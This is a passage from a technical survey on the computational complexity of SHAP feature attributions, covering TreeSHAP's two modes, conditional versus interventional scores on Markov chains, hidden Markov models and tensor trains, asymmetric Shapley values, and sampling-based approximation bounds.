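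Van den Broeck and colleagues give a counterexample with six rows. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur twice each, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) once each. The tree tests X₁ and then X₂. Among the three rows with X₂ = 0, two have X₁ = 0, so

E[F | X₂ = 0] = 2/3 · F(0, 0) + 1/3 · F(1, 0).

TreeSHAP weights both terms by 1/2 instead, because half of all six rows have X₁ = 0.

To see the effect on the scores, suppose F is 1 at (0, 0) and 0 elsewhere, and the instance to explain is (0, 0). A tree can compute F with either feature at the root.

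| Value function | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Scores of X₁, X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3, 1/3 |
| Interventional | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3, 1/3 |
| TreeSHAP, X₁ at the root | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 5/12, 1/4 |
| TreeSHAP, X₂ at the root | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/4, 5/12 |

TreeSHAP uses the conditional value for the feature at the root and the interventional value for the other. The function and the data are symmetric in the two features, so their scores differ only because of the tree's layout.

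The counterexample left open whether a better algorithm could do what the 2020 paper claimed. The #P-hardness theorem applies to decision trees because F(x) = x₀ is a decision tree with a single test, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute exact conditional scores for decision trees on arbitrary tables unless every problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time. The problem TreeSHAP was designed to solve is also #P-hard, even though TreeSHAP takes its distribution from a tree and not from a table. Van den Broeck and colleagues point out that a tree can represent any empirical distribution if it tests the features in order and stores each row's probability at a leaf, and that this tree is at most about twice the size of the table.

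A tree with a single test also shows how much the two sets of scores can differ. In the example with the extra column X₀, TreeSHAP gives X₀ the entire 2/3 and every other feature 0. Conditional SHAP gives X₀ 7/18, and gives x₁ and x₃ 5/36 each because they help to predict X₀.

### What the software computes

The documentation of SHAP, the Python library that made these scores popular, describes two modes for trees.

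The *interventional* mode requires a background dataset and computes interventional SHAP with that dataset's rows as the distribution. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of rows, and the documentation recommends 100 to 1,000. Marzouk and colleagues prove that this computation takes polynomial time for decision trees, because the value of every coalition is an average over all the background rows, so the divisor does not depend on how many rows match.

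The *path-dependent* mode is the 2018 algorithm. It needs no background data because the trained model already stores how many training rows went down each branch.

Since version 0.47 the default setting has been "auto", which selects the interventional mode if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent mode otherwise. Supplying or omitting that data can therefore change which quantity the library computes. Another Python library, shapiq, offers the same two modes.

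Neither mode computes conditional SHAP when the features are dependent. Interventional scores depend only on the function and the background data, but path-dependent scores also depend on the structure of the trees. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that the path-dependent value function approximates neither the conditional nor the interventional one, however large the dataset. It constructs two trees that compute the same function and fit the data almost equally well at their splits, but whose top-scoring features differ for a sizeable share of inputs. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives an example of two trees with identical predictions where the same feature's score is positive for one tree and negative for the other. These differences can matter in lending because, as Filom and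 colleagues note, US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision.

Later papers describe TreeSHAP inconsistently. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* calls it an implementation of interventional SHAP, which is true of only one of its two modes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy, lists both modes and describes the discrepancy between them as widely recognized. *Improving LIME Stability via Density-Awareness*, an applied paper that uses TreeSHAP as a baseline, calls it exact without naming a value function. TreeSHAP is exact for the path-dependent value function, and for the interventional one on the chosen background data.

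## Markov chains and hidden Markov models

All the features in a Markov chain can depend on one another. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* proves that conditional SHAP still takes polynomial time on Markov chains for decision trees, for disjoint DNF formulas (in which no input makes two terms true) and for a broader class of functions called weighted automata. The proof assumes that all starting and transition probabilities are positive. Dependence between features therefore does not by itself explain why conditional SHAP is hard for naive Bayes models and training tables.

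### A chain of four features

Let X₁ be a fair coin flip, and let each of X₂, X₃ and X₄ equal its predecessor with probability 3/4. Two features then agree with probability 3/4 if they are one step apart, 5/8 if two steps apart and 9/16 if three. The instance is (1, 1, 1, 1).

The function F(x) = x₁ is hard to explain when X₁ is the root of a naive Bayes model. In a Markov chain that starts at X₁, the value of a coalition S without X₁ is Pr(X₁ = 1 | x_S). This value depends only on the feature in S closest to X₁, because once we know that feature's value, the features beyond it give no further information about X₁. The eight coalitions of the other three features therefore have only four different values.

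| Closest fixed position | Coalition value | Probability in a random order |
|---|---|---|
| X₂ | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| X₃ | 5/8 | 1/6 |
| X₄ | 9/16 | 1/12 |
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The last column gives the chance that each feature is the closest to X₁ in the chain among the features that come before X₁ in a random order. The average of the values, weighted by these chances, is 125/192, so the score of X₁ is 67/192. In a chain of n features, the chance for position j is 1/(j(j − 1)), and the score is a sum of n terms.

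### Dividing gap by gap

Other functions need a little more work. If the fixed positions are s₁ < s₂ < … < s_k, then

Pr(x_S) = Pr(x_{s₁}) · Pr(x_{s₂} | x_{s₁}) ⋯ Pr(x_{s_k} | x_{s_{k−1}}).

For S = {1, 3} in the example, this is 1/2 · 5/8 = 5/16. The reciprocal is also a product, with one factor for each pair of consecutive fixed positions. Under naive Bayes, the reciprocal did not factor this way.

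The fixed positions also divide the open positions into gaps, and open positions in different gaps are independent given the fixed ones. Suppose F outputs 1 if certain features have prescribed values and 0 otherwise, like a single leaf of a decision tree. Let q(i, j) be the probability that the positions strictly between i and j meet F's conditions, given x_i and x_j. We treat the ends of the chain as fixed positions 0 and n + 1. Then v(S) is the product of q(i, j) over all consecutive fixed positions, or 0 if the instance violates one of F's conditions at a fixed position. For F = x₁ AND x₄ and S = {2}, the left gap contributes 3/4 and the right gap 5/8, so v(S) = 15/32.

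Let W(j, k) be the sum of these products, up to position j, over all coalitions of size k whose last member is j. Starting from W(0, 0) = 1, we can fill in the table from left to right:

W(j, k) = c_j · Σ_{i<j} W(i, k − 1) · q(i, j),

where c_j is 0 if the instance violates a condition at position j and 1 otherwise. The sum of all coalition values of size k is then

v_k = Σ_i W(i, k) · q(i, n + 1).

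The sweep stores only the last fixed position and the coalition's size. For F = x₁ AND x₄, it gives v₀, …, v₄ = 9/32, 33/16, 69/16, 7/2 and 1.

We score a feature by running the sweep twice, once with the feature always fixed and once with it always open, and then applying the Shapley weights. X₁ and X₄ each score 35/128. F ignores X₂ and X₃, but they each score 11/128 because they carry information about X₁ and X₄. The scores sum to 23/32, which equals 1 − 9/32.

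A decision tree is a weighted sum of such functions, one for each leaf, so its scores follow by linearity, as do those of linear regressions and additive tree ensembles. With 100 features, there are about 10³⁰ coalitions, but each sweep fills in only about 5,000 entries per leaf. The sweep divides only by probabilities of parts of the instance, so it works even if some transition probabilities are zero, as long as the instance has positive probability.

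### Weighted automata

The published proof is more general. A weighted automaton of size d has a d × d matrix A_σ for each symbol σ, a starting vector α and a final vector β. It assigns the sequence w = w₁…wₙ the number

f(w) = αᵀ · A_{w₁} ⋯ A_{wₙ} · β.

Hidden Markov models compute probabilities in this way, but a weighted automaton's entries can be any real numbers. For example, let A₀ be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, let A₁ have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and let α = (1, 0) and β = (0, 1). Each 1 in w adds 1 to the upper right entry of the product, so f(w) is the number of 1s in w.

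The proof writes each coalition as a pattern, with the symbol # at every open position. In the four-feature example, the coalition {1, 3} is 1#1#. The sum of all coalition values of size k is

v_k = Σ_p Σ_w [p is a size-k pattern of the instance] · f(w) · Pr(w) · [w matches p] / Pr(p),

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. There are exponentially many patterns p and sequences w. But a small automaton can compute each factor, reading p, w or both in step, and three operations combine these automata without listing the sequences.

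The first operation multiplies two functions. The new matrices contain all products of an entry of one automaton's matrix with an entry of the other's (the Kronecker product), so the sizes multiply. The second, projection, takes an automaton that reads w and p together and sums over w, which leaves an automaton that reads only p. At each position, it adds up the matrices for all the symbols that w could have there. The third adds the outputs for all sequences of length n:

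Σ_w f(w) = αᵀ · (Σ_σ A_σ)ⁿ · β.

For the automaton that counts 1s, the matrix in brackets has rows (2, 1) and (0, 2), and the result is n · 2^(n−1), the total number of 1s in all binary sequences of length n. A product of n brackets replaces a sum of exponentially many terms, as it did for independent features.

The remaining difficulty is the division, because the reciprocal of a weighted automaton's output is not in general the output of another small automaton. For a Markov chain it is. An automaton for 1/Pr(p) remembers the current position, the last fixed position and the symbol there. When it reaches the next fixed symbol, it multiplies its output by the reciprocal of one conditional probability. For the pattern a#a#b, it computes

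1 / [ Pr(w₁ = a) · Pr(w₃ = a | w₁ = a) · Pr(w₅ = b | w₃ = a) ].

Disjoint DNF formulas are easy to convert into weighted automata. The paper's example is

(x₁ AND x₃ AND x₄) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₂ AND NOT x₃),

whose terms correspond to the patterns 1#11, 011# and #10#. A small automaton can recognize each pattern, and adding their outputs gives the value of the formula because at most one term is true. A decision tree with outputs 0 and 1 becomes a disjoint DNF with one term for each leaf that outputs 1.

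This construction establishes polynomial time, but following it literally is inefficient. For 20 binary features and coalitions of size 10, multiplying the component sizes gives about 19 million states, not counting the predictor's, while there are only about a million coalitions. Most of the 19 million states are unreachable because their components record different current positions, so a practical implementation would leave them out.

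### Functions that read the features in another order

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* suggests deterministic decomposable circuits as a natural next class to study. Explaining these circuits is easy when features are independent, but a short reduction shows that it is #P-hard when the features follow a Markov chain.

Given any CNF formula, we give each occurrence of a variable its own feature. The clauses then share no features, so their AND is decomposable, and we can rewrite each clause to make its OR gates deterministic. In the Markov chain, we place all occurrences of the same variable next to each other. The first is a fair coin flip, and the others copy their predecessors. The circuit's mean is then the fraction of assignments that satisfy the original formula, and by the efficiency identity we can compute this mean from the scores. Copying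 makes some transition probabilities zero, but we can allow a tiny chance of error at each copy without changing the rounded count of satisfying assignments.

For the formula (x₁ OR x₂) AND (NOT x₁ OR x₂), the circuit has four features. If they were all independent, its mean would be 3/4 · 3/4 = 9/16. With copying, the mean is 1/2, because the formula is true exactly when x₂ = 1.

As with logistic regression, E[F] itself is hard to compute here. The circuit groups the features by clause, while the chain groups them by variable. A weighted automaton has to read the features in the chain's order, and may need to be exponentially larger than the circuit to do so.

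### When the state is hidden

In a hidden Markov model, the features are the observations, not the states that form the chain. Marzouk and colleagues show that conditional SHAP is #P-hard for decision trees, linear regression and weighted automata when the features follow such a model. They derive this from the hardness result for naive Bayes models, which are hidden Markov models whose state never changes.

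A hidden Markov model whose state never changes emits a symbol at each position, with probabilities that depend on the state and the position. If the first symbol always equals the state, the visible features follow a naive Bayes distribution with X₁ as the root, and F(x) = x₁ is hard to explain. A single unobserved binary variable can therefore make the problem hard, although this version needs the very uneven probabilities used in the naive Bayes proof. If the state is the row number of a training table, the problem is hard even with ordinary probabilities.

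If the emission probabilities cannot vary with position, the hidden state can also include the position, which multiplies the number of states by about n.

A Markov chain is a hidden Markov model in which each symbol reveals the state. In both models, Pr(x_S) is a product of matrices, which we can compute by updating a vector with one entry per state. Fixing the symbol at a position in a Markov chain leaves only one possible state, so the vector has a single nonzero entry. The product therefore splits at each fixed position into numbers, whose reciprocals we can multiply to get 1/Pr(x_S).

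A symbol from a hidden state only shifts the odds between the states. The probability we divide by can then depend on every symbol fixed so far. With likelihood ratios of 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, each the square of the one before, every coalition of tests leads to different odds. After 30 tests there are more than a billion possible odds, so the last fixed position and the coalition's size are no longer enough to determine them. Interventional SHAP does not involve this division and remains tractable on hidden Markov models.

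### Between a chain and a star

The graph of a Markov chain is a path, and the graph of a naive Bayes model is a star, so both are trees. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved a hardness result for bounded-treewidth networks, but it does not show which other trees are hard. Companeetz and colleagues' algorithm for rooted trees computes only asymmetric scores. There seems to be no published classification of trees for conditional SHAP, but the methods above settle many cases.

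Tree-shaped distributions with few endpoints are also tractable. Fixing some features cuts the tree into pieces that are independent given the fixed features, just as it cuts a chain into gaps. For a single leaf of a decision tree, v(S) is again a product with one factor per piece. If the distribution's tree has b endpoints, each piece borders at most b fixed features, because each border leads towards a different endpoint. There are then on the order of n^b possible pieces, and a sweep from the endpoints inwards can keep track of them. A chain has two endpoints and about n² gaps. Three chains that meet at one feature have on the order of n³ pieces, which is still polynomial.

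Limiting the number of neighbours does not help. Take a training table with n columns and arrange the features in the order

R₁, X₁, R₂, X₂, …, Rₙ, Xₙ.

R₁ is a randomly chosen row number, each later R copies the previous one, and X_i is the entry in column i of that row. The graph is a path of Rs with one X attached to each, so no feature has more than three neighbours. F outputs 1 if R₁ is the instance's row and 0 otherwise. The other Rs act like the copied columns in the proof for training data, and we can add more of them at the end. The rest of that proof applies, so computing the score of R₁ is #P-hard.

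The same example is a second-order Markov chain, in which each feature depends on at most the two before it. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* remarks, without proof, that its method extends easily to chains of small higher order. In general it does not, even if we add tiny copying errors to make all the probabilities positive. Separating the past from the future in a second-order chain takes two consecutive fixed positions, so if a coalition fixes only Xs, the Rs between them act as a hidden state.

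Each R has as many possible values as the table has rows. If every feature is binary and all probabilities are ordinary fractions, the complexity for trees with many endpoints appears to be an open question.

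## Interventional, baseline and asymmetric Shapley scores

Let F(x) = x₀, with naive Bayes data and X₀ as the root. The conditional score of X₀ is NP-hard to compute, but its interventional score is 1 − Pr(X₀ = 1). Every test has an interventional score of 0, because F ignores the tests and fixing them no longer affects how we draw X₀. In the earlier example with a prior of 1/2 and two tests with likelihood ratios of 2, the interventional score of X₀ is 1/2 and its conditional score is 31/90. The two scores use the same model, data and instance, and differ only in how they define a coalition's value.

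Marzouk and colleagues compare the three value functions for decision trees, additive tree ensembles, linear regression and weighted automata. The results are the same for all four classes of functions:

| Distribution | Baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Empirical | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Hidden Markov model | polynomial | polynomial | #P-hard |

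Van den Broeck and colleagues proved #P-hardness for training tables, which is a stronger result than the NP-hard entry. If P ≠ NP, the lower two rows show a strict complexity gap between conditional scores and the other two scores. Logistic regression and voting forests have no such gap because all three scores are hard.

Baseline scores are a special case of interventional scores. A table whose only row is the reference input gives the same coalition values, so interventional scores are at least as hard to compute as baseline scores for any class of distributions that includes such tables.

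The paper also covers global scores, which average a feature's score over all inputs drawn from the distribution. For interventional scores, this average is always zero. If we draw the instance and the replacement values independently from the same distribution, swapping them shows that each coalition has the same average value as its complement, so the feature's positive and negative contributions cancel. In a linear model, for example, the score w_i(x_i − E[X_i]) has mean zero. This cancellation does not occur for global baseline scores.

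### Overwriting instead of conditioning

The conditional value function divides by Pr(x_S), which changes with S. The interventional one has no such denominator:

v(S) = Σ_z F(x_S; z) · Pr(z).

The coalition only determines which entries of z to overwrite with the instance's values, and we can decide this separately for each feature.

The coin argument for independent features therefore works here for any distribution. We draw z from the data distribution and overwrite each feature with the instance's value, independently with probability t. As before, the score of feature i is an integral over t from 0 to 1. The integrand is the expected output if we always overwrite i minus the expected output if we never do. About n expected values are enough to compute the integral.

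We return to the Markov chain of four features from the previous section, with F = x₁ AND x₄ and the instance (1, 1, 1, 1). If we always overwrite X₁, the output is 1 whenever the fourth entry is 1, which has probability t + (1 − t)/2. If we never overwrite X₁, the expected output is t/2 + (1 − t) · 9/32. The difference is 7/32 + 9t/32, and integrating it over t from 0 to 1 gives X₁ a score of 23/64. X₄ has the same score by symmetry, and X₂ and X₃ score 0. The conditional scores were 35/128 for X₁ and X₄ and 11/128 for X₂ and X₃. Both sets of scores sum to 23/32.

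Whether interventional scores are tractable depends on whether we can compute the mean of F after random overwriting. In a hidden Markov model, overwriting changes only the probabilities with which each state emits its symbols, so the result is another hidden Markov model. A table with m rows becomes an average of m product distributions, one per row. A naive Bayes distribution becomes a weighted average of product distributions, one for each value of the root. On tables and naive Bayes data, we can therefore compute interventional scores in polynomial time for every function whose mean under independence can be computed in polynomial time, including deterministic decomposable circuits. This does not extend to circuits on Markov chains, where E[F] is #P-hard to compute. Interventional scores also satisfy the efficiency identity, so computing them would give us E[F].

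For decision trees there is an even more direct method. Sundararajan and Najmi observe that an interventional score is the average of baseline scores whose reference input comes from the distribution, so it is enough to score one leaf against one reference. Suppose x meets the leaf's conditions on a features where the reference does not, and the reference meets them on b features where x does not. If neither input meets some condition, all scores are zero. Otherwise, the output is 1 exactly when the coalition contains all of the a features and none of the b features. In a random order, one of the a features switches the output on if the others in its group come before it and the b features come after it. Its score is therefore

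(a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!,

and each of the b features scores −a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!. Consider the leaf x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0, with the instance (1, 1, 1) and the reference (0, 0, 0). Here a = 2 and b = 1, so x₁ and x₂ score 1/6 each and x₃ scores −1/3. With a background table, we add these scores over all leaves and average them over the rows.

### Tensor trains

For weighted automata, Marzouk and colleagues use the same operations as the proof for Markov chains, but they replace the automaton for 1/Pr(x_S) with one that checks the overwriting one position at a time. Their later paper, *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, expresses the calculation with tensors, which makes it easy to see how the sums merge.

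A tensor is an array with any number of indices. The 2ⁿ coalition values form a tensor with n binary indices s₁, …, sₙ, where s_j = 1 if feature j belongs to the coalition. A tensor train stores a tensor compactly as small matrices, one for each value of the index at each position. Each entry of the tensor is the product of the matrices for its index values, with a vector at each end. On sequences of fixed length, a weighted automaton is a tensor train that uses the same matrices at every position.

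Suppose F and the distribution are both tensor trains, with matrices M_j[·] and P_j[·]. Then the interventional coalition values are a tensor train too, with the matrices

V_j[1] = (Σ_z P_j[z]) ⊗ M_j[x_j],

V_j[0] = Σ_z P_j[z] ⊗ M_j[z],

where z runs over the possible values of feature j and ⊗ is the Kronecker product. If j is in the coalition, F receives x_j whatever the distribution generates. Otherwise F receives the generated value.

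The Shapley weights form a second tensor train. To score feature i, we give each coalition S a signed weight, which is positive if S contains i and negative if it does not. The weight's magnitude is k! (n − k − 1)! / n!, where k is the number of features in S other than i. (The paper's definition counts all of S even when S contains i, which must be a slip because the weight would be undefined for the full set.) The matrices G_j[s_j] count k, G_i supplies the sign, and the final vector converts the count into the weight's magnitude. With three features and i = 1, the coalitions {1, 3} and {3} both have k = 1, so their weights are +1/6 and −1/6.

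The score is the sum over all coalitions of signed weight times value. Because both factors are products over positions, this sum is itself a product:

φ_i = aᵀ · Π_j ( G_j[0] ⊗ V_j[0] + G_j[1] ⊗ V_j[1] ) · b,

where a and b combine the end vectors of the two trains. Summing over an index that two tensors share is called contraction. The n brackets replace both the sum over 2ⁿ coalitions and the sum over all inputs. With 100 features and five states each for F and the distribution, each bracket is a matrix with 2,500 rows. Conditional scores would need one more factor, 1/Pr(x_S), which in general is not a small tensor train.

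Matrix multiplication is associative, so many processors can share the work by multiplying neighbouring pairs of matrices simultaneously, then neighbouring pairs of the results, and so on. With 1,024 features, ten rounds replace 1,023 successive multiplications. Marzouk and colleagues prove that the scores lie in the class NC², so polynomially many processors can compute them in a number of steps proportional to the square of the logarithm of the input size. The result covers decision trees, additive tree ensembles, linear models and linear recurrent networks, with any tensor-train distribution.

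The one-dimensional arrangement is essential, because interventional SHAP is #P-hard for tensor networks of arbitrary shape, even when the inputs are uniform. A two-dimensional grid with one row per clause and one column per variable can represent any CNF formula, if the tensors in each column ensure that all clauses use the same value of that variable.

### Asymmetric scores

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which keep the conditional value function but change the orders over which we average. Given a causal graph, in which an arrow from i to j means that j depends on i, the method averages only over the orders in which every cause precedes its effects. The scores still add up to F(x) − E[F], but two features that carry the same information can now have different scores.

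Companeetz and colleagues study how hard these scores are to compute when the Bayesian network defining the distribution is also the causal graph. For naive Bayes networks, they prove that asymmetric scores for a family of functions can be computed in polynomial time if and only if ordinary Shapley scores for that family can be computed in polynomial time under product distributions. Asymmetric scores for decision trees can therefore be computed in polynomial time on naive Bayes data, although ordinary conditional scores are NP-hard to compute there.

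In a naive Bayes network, the root X₀ comes first in every permitted order, so its score is a single difference:

φ₀ = E[F | x₀] − E[F].

Given X₀, the other features are independent, so E[F | x₀] is a mean under a product distribution, and E[F] is a weighted average of such means, one for each value of X₀. The other features can follow X₀ in any order, so their scores are ordinary Shapley scores under the product distribution with X₀ fixed at x₀. The denominators are no longer a problem, because every nonempty coalition contains X₀ and has probability Pr(x₀) times one factor for each other member.

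For the converse, any product distribution can be written as a naive Bayes network by choosing one feature as a root that has no influence on the others. A uniformly random order of the features is equally likely to start with any of them, so averaging the asymmetric scores over all choices of root gives the ordinary Shapley scores.

For other rooted trees, Companeetz and colleagues group the permitted orders by the set of features that precede the one being scored, since the change in value depends only on this set. In one test, they removed some edges from the benchmark network *Child* to eliminate cycles. The resulting network has 7.41 × 10¹¹ permitted orders but only about 2,003 such sets per feature on average, which their program found in less than a second. A chain with the root at one end has only one permitted order, so each score is the difference between two coalition values. Grouping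 does not help in a naive Bayes network with n tests, where 2^(n−1) different sets can precede a given test, so a fast algorithm for that network needs the argument above.

As the paper points out, the arrows of a Bayesian network do not necessarily represent causes. Suppose a disease X₀ has probability 1/2, and a test X₁ is positive with probability 1/2 if the disease is present and 1/4 if it is absent. Let F return the test result, and let the instance be (1, 1). With the arrow from disease to test, the disease scores 1/2 − 3/8 = 1/8 and the test scores 1/2. A network with the arrow reversed can represent exactly the same distribution, so the data alone cannot determine which direction is right. In that network, the test comes first and scores 5/8, and the disease scores 0.

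### Which score to use

If we add a second test X₂ with the same probabilities as the first and keep F(x) = x₁, the four definitions give four different explanations of the instance (1, 1, 1).

| Score | Disease X₀ | First test X₁ | Second test X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/18 | 5/9 | 1/72 |
| Asymmetric | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Interventional | 0 | 5/8 | 0 |
| Baseline, reference (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

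Conditional scores measure how much learning a feature's value changes the prediction we expect. Asymmetric scores measure the same thing when we learn causes before effects. Interventional scores measure how much entering the value into the model changes its average output, and baseline scores measure the change relative to one reference input.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that interventional scores are the right choice. In their main example, F(x) = x₁ and X₂ always equals X₁, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the instance (1, 1), conditional SHAP gives both features 1/4, although F ignores X₂. Interventional SHAP gives 1/2 and 0.

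Janzing and colleagues distinguish a feature of the real world from the number that a program receives as input. Real features may influence one another in unknown ways, but the inputs are certainly the causes of the program's output. To measure the effect of some inputs, we set them to the instance's values and leave the others at their usual joint distribution. This gives exactly the interventional value function and requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world. Lundberg and Lee had treated the interventional version as an approximation to the conditional one, valid when features are independent. Janzing and colleagues consider it the correct quantity and warn against "improving" it with better estimates of the conditional one.

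Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in real data. They trained a linear model on ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the measurements. Conditional SHAP still gave nonzero scores to the other seven. This is consistent with Shapley's axiom that a player who never changes the value of a coalition receives nothing, because the axiom applies to v, and with conditional expectations a feature can change v without affecting F. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a feature it was designed to ignore.

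According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite side, arguing that interventional scores evaluate the model on inputs that never occur in the data and can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features. To see how, let X₁ and X₂ still always be equal, as in the previous example, with F(0, 0) = F(0, 1) = 0 and F(1, 1) = 1, but let F(1, 0) = c. The input (1, 0) never occurs, so training does not constrain c. At the instance (1, 1), the interventional scores are (1 + c)/4 and (1 − c)/4. With c = 9 they are 5/2 and −2, although the model outputs only 0 or 1 on every input that can occur. The conditional scores are 1/4 each for any c. Frye and colleagues, and later Taufiq and colleagues, developed variants of SHAP that stay closer to the data.

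With c = 1, F returns x₁ at every input, and with c = 0 it returns x₁ AND x₂. Both objections arise because these two models agree on all the data and differ only at (1, 0). Conditional scores are the same for both models, which is a defect if we want to know what the program does with its inputs. Interventional scores differ, but only because they depend on the output at (1, 0), an input that no real case will ever have. The interventional score seems the better choice for debugging a model or checking whether it uses a forbidden feature. The conditional score is more suitable for asking what we can learn about the prediction from a feature's value in the population the data come from.

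Critics of conditional scores also disagree with each other. Let F = X₁ + X₂, where the features are independent and equal 2 with probabilities p and q, and 1 otherwise. At the instance (2, 2), interventional SHAP gives 1 − p and 1 − q. Sundararajan and Najmi object that these scores differ when p ≠ q, even though F is symmetric in the two features. They prefer baseline SHAP, which gives each feature 1 if the reference is (1, 1). Janzing and colleagues reply that a feature value further from its mean should receive more credit for moving the output away from the mean output. The two scores again measure different things, since interventional SHAP compares the prediction with an average prediction and baseline SHAP compares it with the prediction at a chosen input.

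Papers from 2026 add practical considerations but do not settle the dispute. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that conditional scores inherit the errors of whatever method estimates the conditional distributions. Its own method explains predictions without access to the model, which makes interventional scores unavailable. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examined a variant that draws each missing feature separately from its own marginal distribution. This breaks even the dependence among the missing features and makes unrealistic inputs more common. The analysts in the study still rated the variant the clearest, although clarity is not evidence of accuracy. The variant also takes little computation. It is SHAP under a product distribution, so its scores are exactly as hard to compute as the mean of F under independent features.

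A fast algorithm for one score helps little in computing another. For F(x) = x₀ on naive Bayes data, we already know the interventional score, so finding the correction that turns it into the conditional score is exactly as hard as computing the conditional score itself.

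## Approximate explanations

The score of X₀ on naive Bayes data is NP-hard to compute exactly, but an ordinary computer can estimate it to within 0.05 almost instantly. How hard approximation is depends on how we measure the error. An estimate has additive error e if it lies within e of the true score, and relative error r if it lies within r times the size of the true score. An additive error of 0.04 is 10% of a score of 0.4, but 40,000 times a score of one in a million. If the true score is 0, an estimate with a relative guarantee has to be exactly 0.

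### Sampling random orders

A Shapley score is an average over all orders of the features, so we can estimate it by drawing m random orders and averaging the changes. If the outputs of F lie between 0 and 1, every change lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers strays from its mean, then gives

Pr( |estimate − φ_i| ≥ e ) ≤ 2 · exp(−m e²/2).

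Therefore, (2/e²) · ln(2/d) orders are enough for an additive error of e with failure probability d. For e = d = 0.05, this is about 2,950 orders, however many features there are. For all n scores to be accurate at once, we replace d with d/n. Each order supplies a change for every feature, so about 6,600 orders are enough for 100 features.

Each change is a difference between two coalition values. For F(x) = x₀ on naive Bayes data, Bayes' rule gives these values exactly. For other functions they can be #P-hard to compute, but we can estimate the change by sampling instead. Let S be the set of features that come before feature i in the sampled order. We draw one input z from the data distribution given the instance's values on S and i, draw another input z′ given only the instance's values on S, and use F(z) − F(z′) as the change. This estimate still lies between −1 and 1 and its mean is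 the exact change, so the same number of samples is enough.

If conditional probabilities are easy to compute, we can draw z one feature at a time, each given the values already chosen. With a training table, we can pick a random row that agrees with the instance on S. Tractable inference therefore lets us efficiently approximate conditional SHAP within an additive error for every bounded function we can evaluate quickly, including sigmoid networks and voting forests.

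Companeetz and colleagues prove a similar result for asymmetric scores when both the coalition values and the sampling of orders are approximate. If the coalition values are off by at most ε and the sampled orders are close to uniform, on the order of 1/ε² samples keep the additive error proportional to the combined error from these two sources. Taking more samples does not remove errors in the coalition values.

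### Why sampling does not solve number partitioning

The naive Bayes reduction needs the score far more precisely than this. With no exact split, φ₀ is about 1/2. A single pair of exact splits, each of size k, raises it by the Shapley weight a_k = k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!. For 20 numbers that split ten and ten, the increase is

10! · 10! / 21! = 1/3,879,876 ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁷.

To tell the two cases apart, we need an additive error of about half this. The changes for X₀ all lie between 0 and 1, which cuts the number of orders Hoeffding's inequality requires to a quarter. We still need about 10¹⁴ orders for a 5% chance of failure, whereas going through all 2²⁰ (about a million) coalitions gives the exact answer. A sharper inequality would hardly help, because the posteriors in the reduction are close to 0 about as often as they are close to 1, so the changes vary almost as much as numbers between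 0 and 1 can.

Sampling works much better if we pair each order with its reverse, because each set of tests then appears together with its complement. The two changes average about 1/2 unless the set is an exact split, when they average about 1. This removes almost all the noise, so we only have to sample until we hit a split. A random order hits one with probability 2a₁₀, about one in 1.9 million, so we need about 5.8 million pairs for a 95% chance of hitting a split. This is still more than the number of coalitions, and a_k roughly halves with every number we add to the list.

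*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why pairing helps in general. The scores stay the same if we replace v(S) with half the difference between v(S) and the value of S's complement. Each change in this new function is the average of the corresponding changes in v for an order and its reverse. Pairing therefore removes the part of v that adds noise to the estimates without affecting the scores.

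In the reduction, φ₀ is about 1/2, so an additive error of 0.05 is a relative error of about 10%. The theorem about naive Bayes therefore does not rule out good relative approximations.

### Counting satisfying assignments and subtracting

Relative approximation is hard for DNF formulas, even with uniform inputs. An FPRAS (fully polynomial-time randomized approximation scheme) takes a tolerance r and returns an estimate whose relative error is at most r with probability at least 3/4. It runs in time polynomial in the input size and 1/r.

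Karp, Luby and Madras published an FPRAS for counting the satisfying assignments of DNF formulas in 1989, although exact counting is #P-hard. Their method picks a term with probability proportional to the number of assignments that satisfy it, then picks one of those assignments at random. The sample is a hit if it satisfies no earlier term. Multiplying the hit rate by the sum of the terms' counts estimates the number of satisfying assignments. Testing random inputs instead would not work, since a single term with 60 variables is true for only one input in 2⁶⁰.

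For (x₁ AND x₃) OR (x₂ AND x₃), each term has two satisfying assignments. Three of the four possible samples are hits, so the formula has 4 · 3/4 = 3 satisfying assignments. With t terms, the hit rate is at least 1/t, so polynomially many samples are enough.

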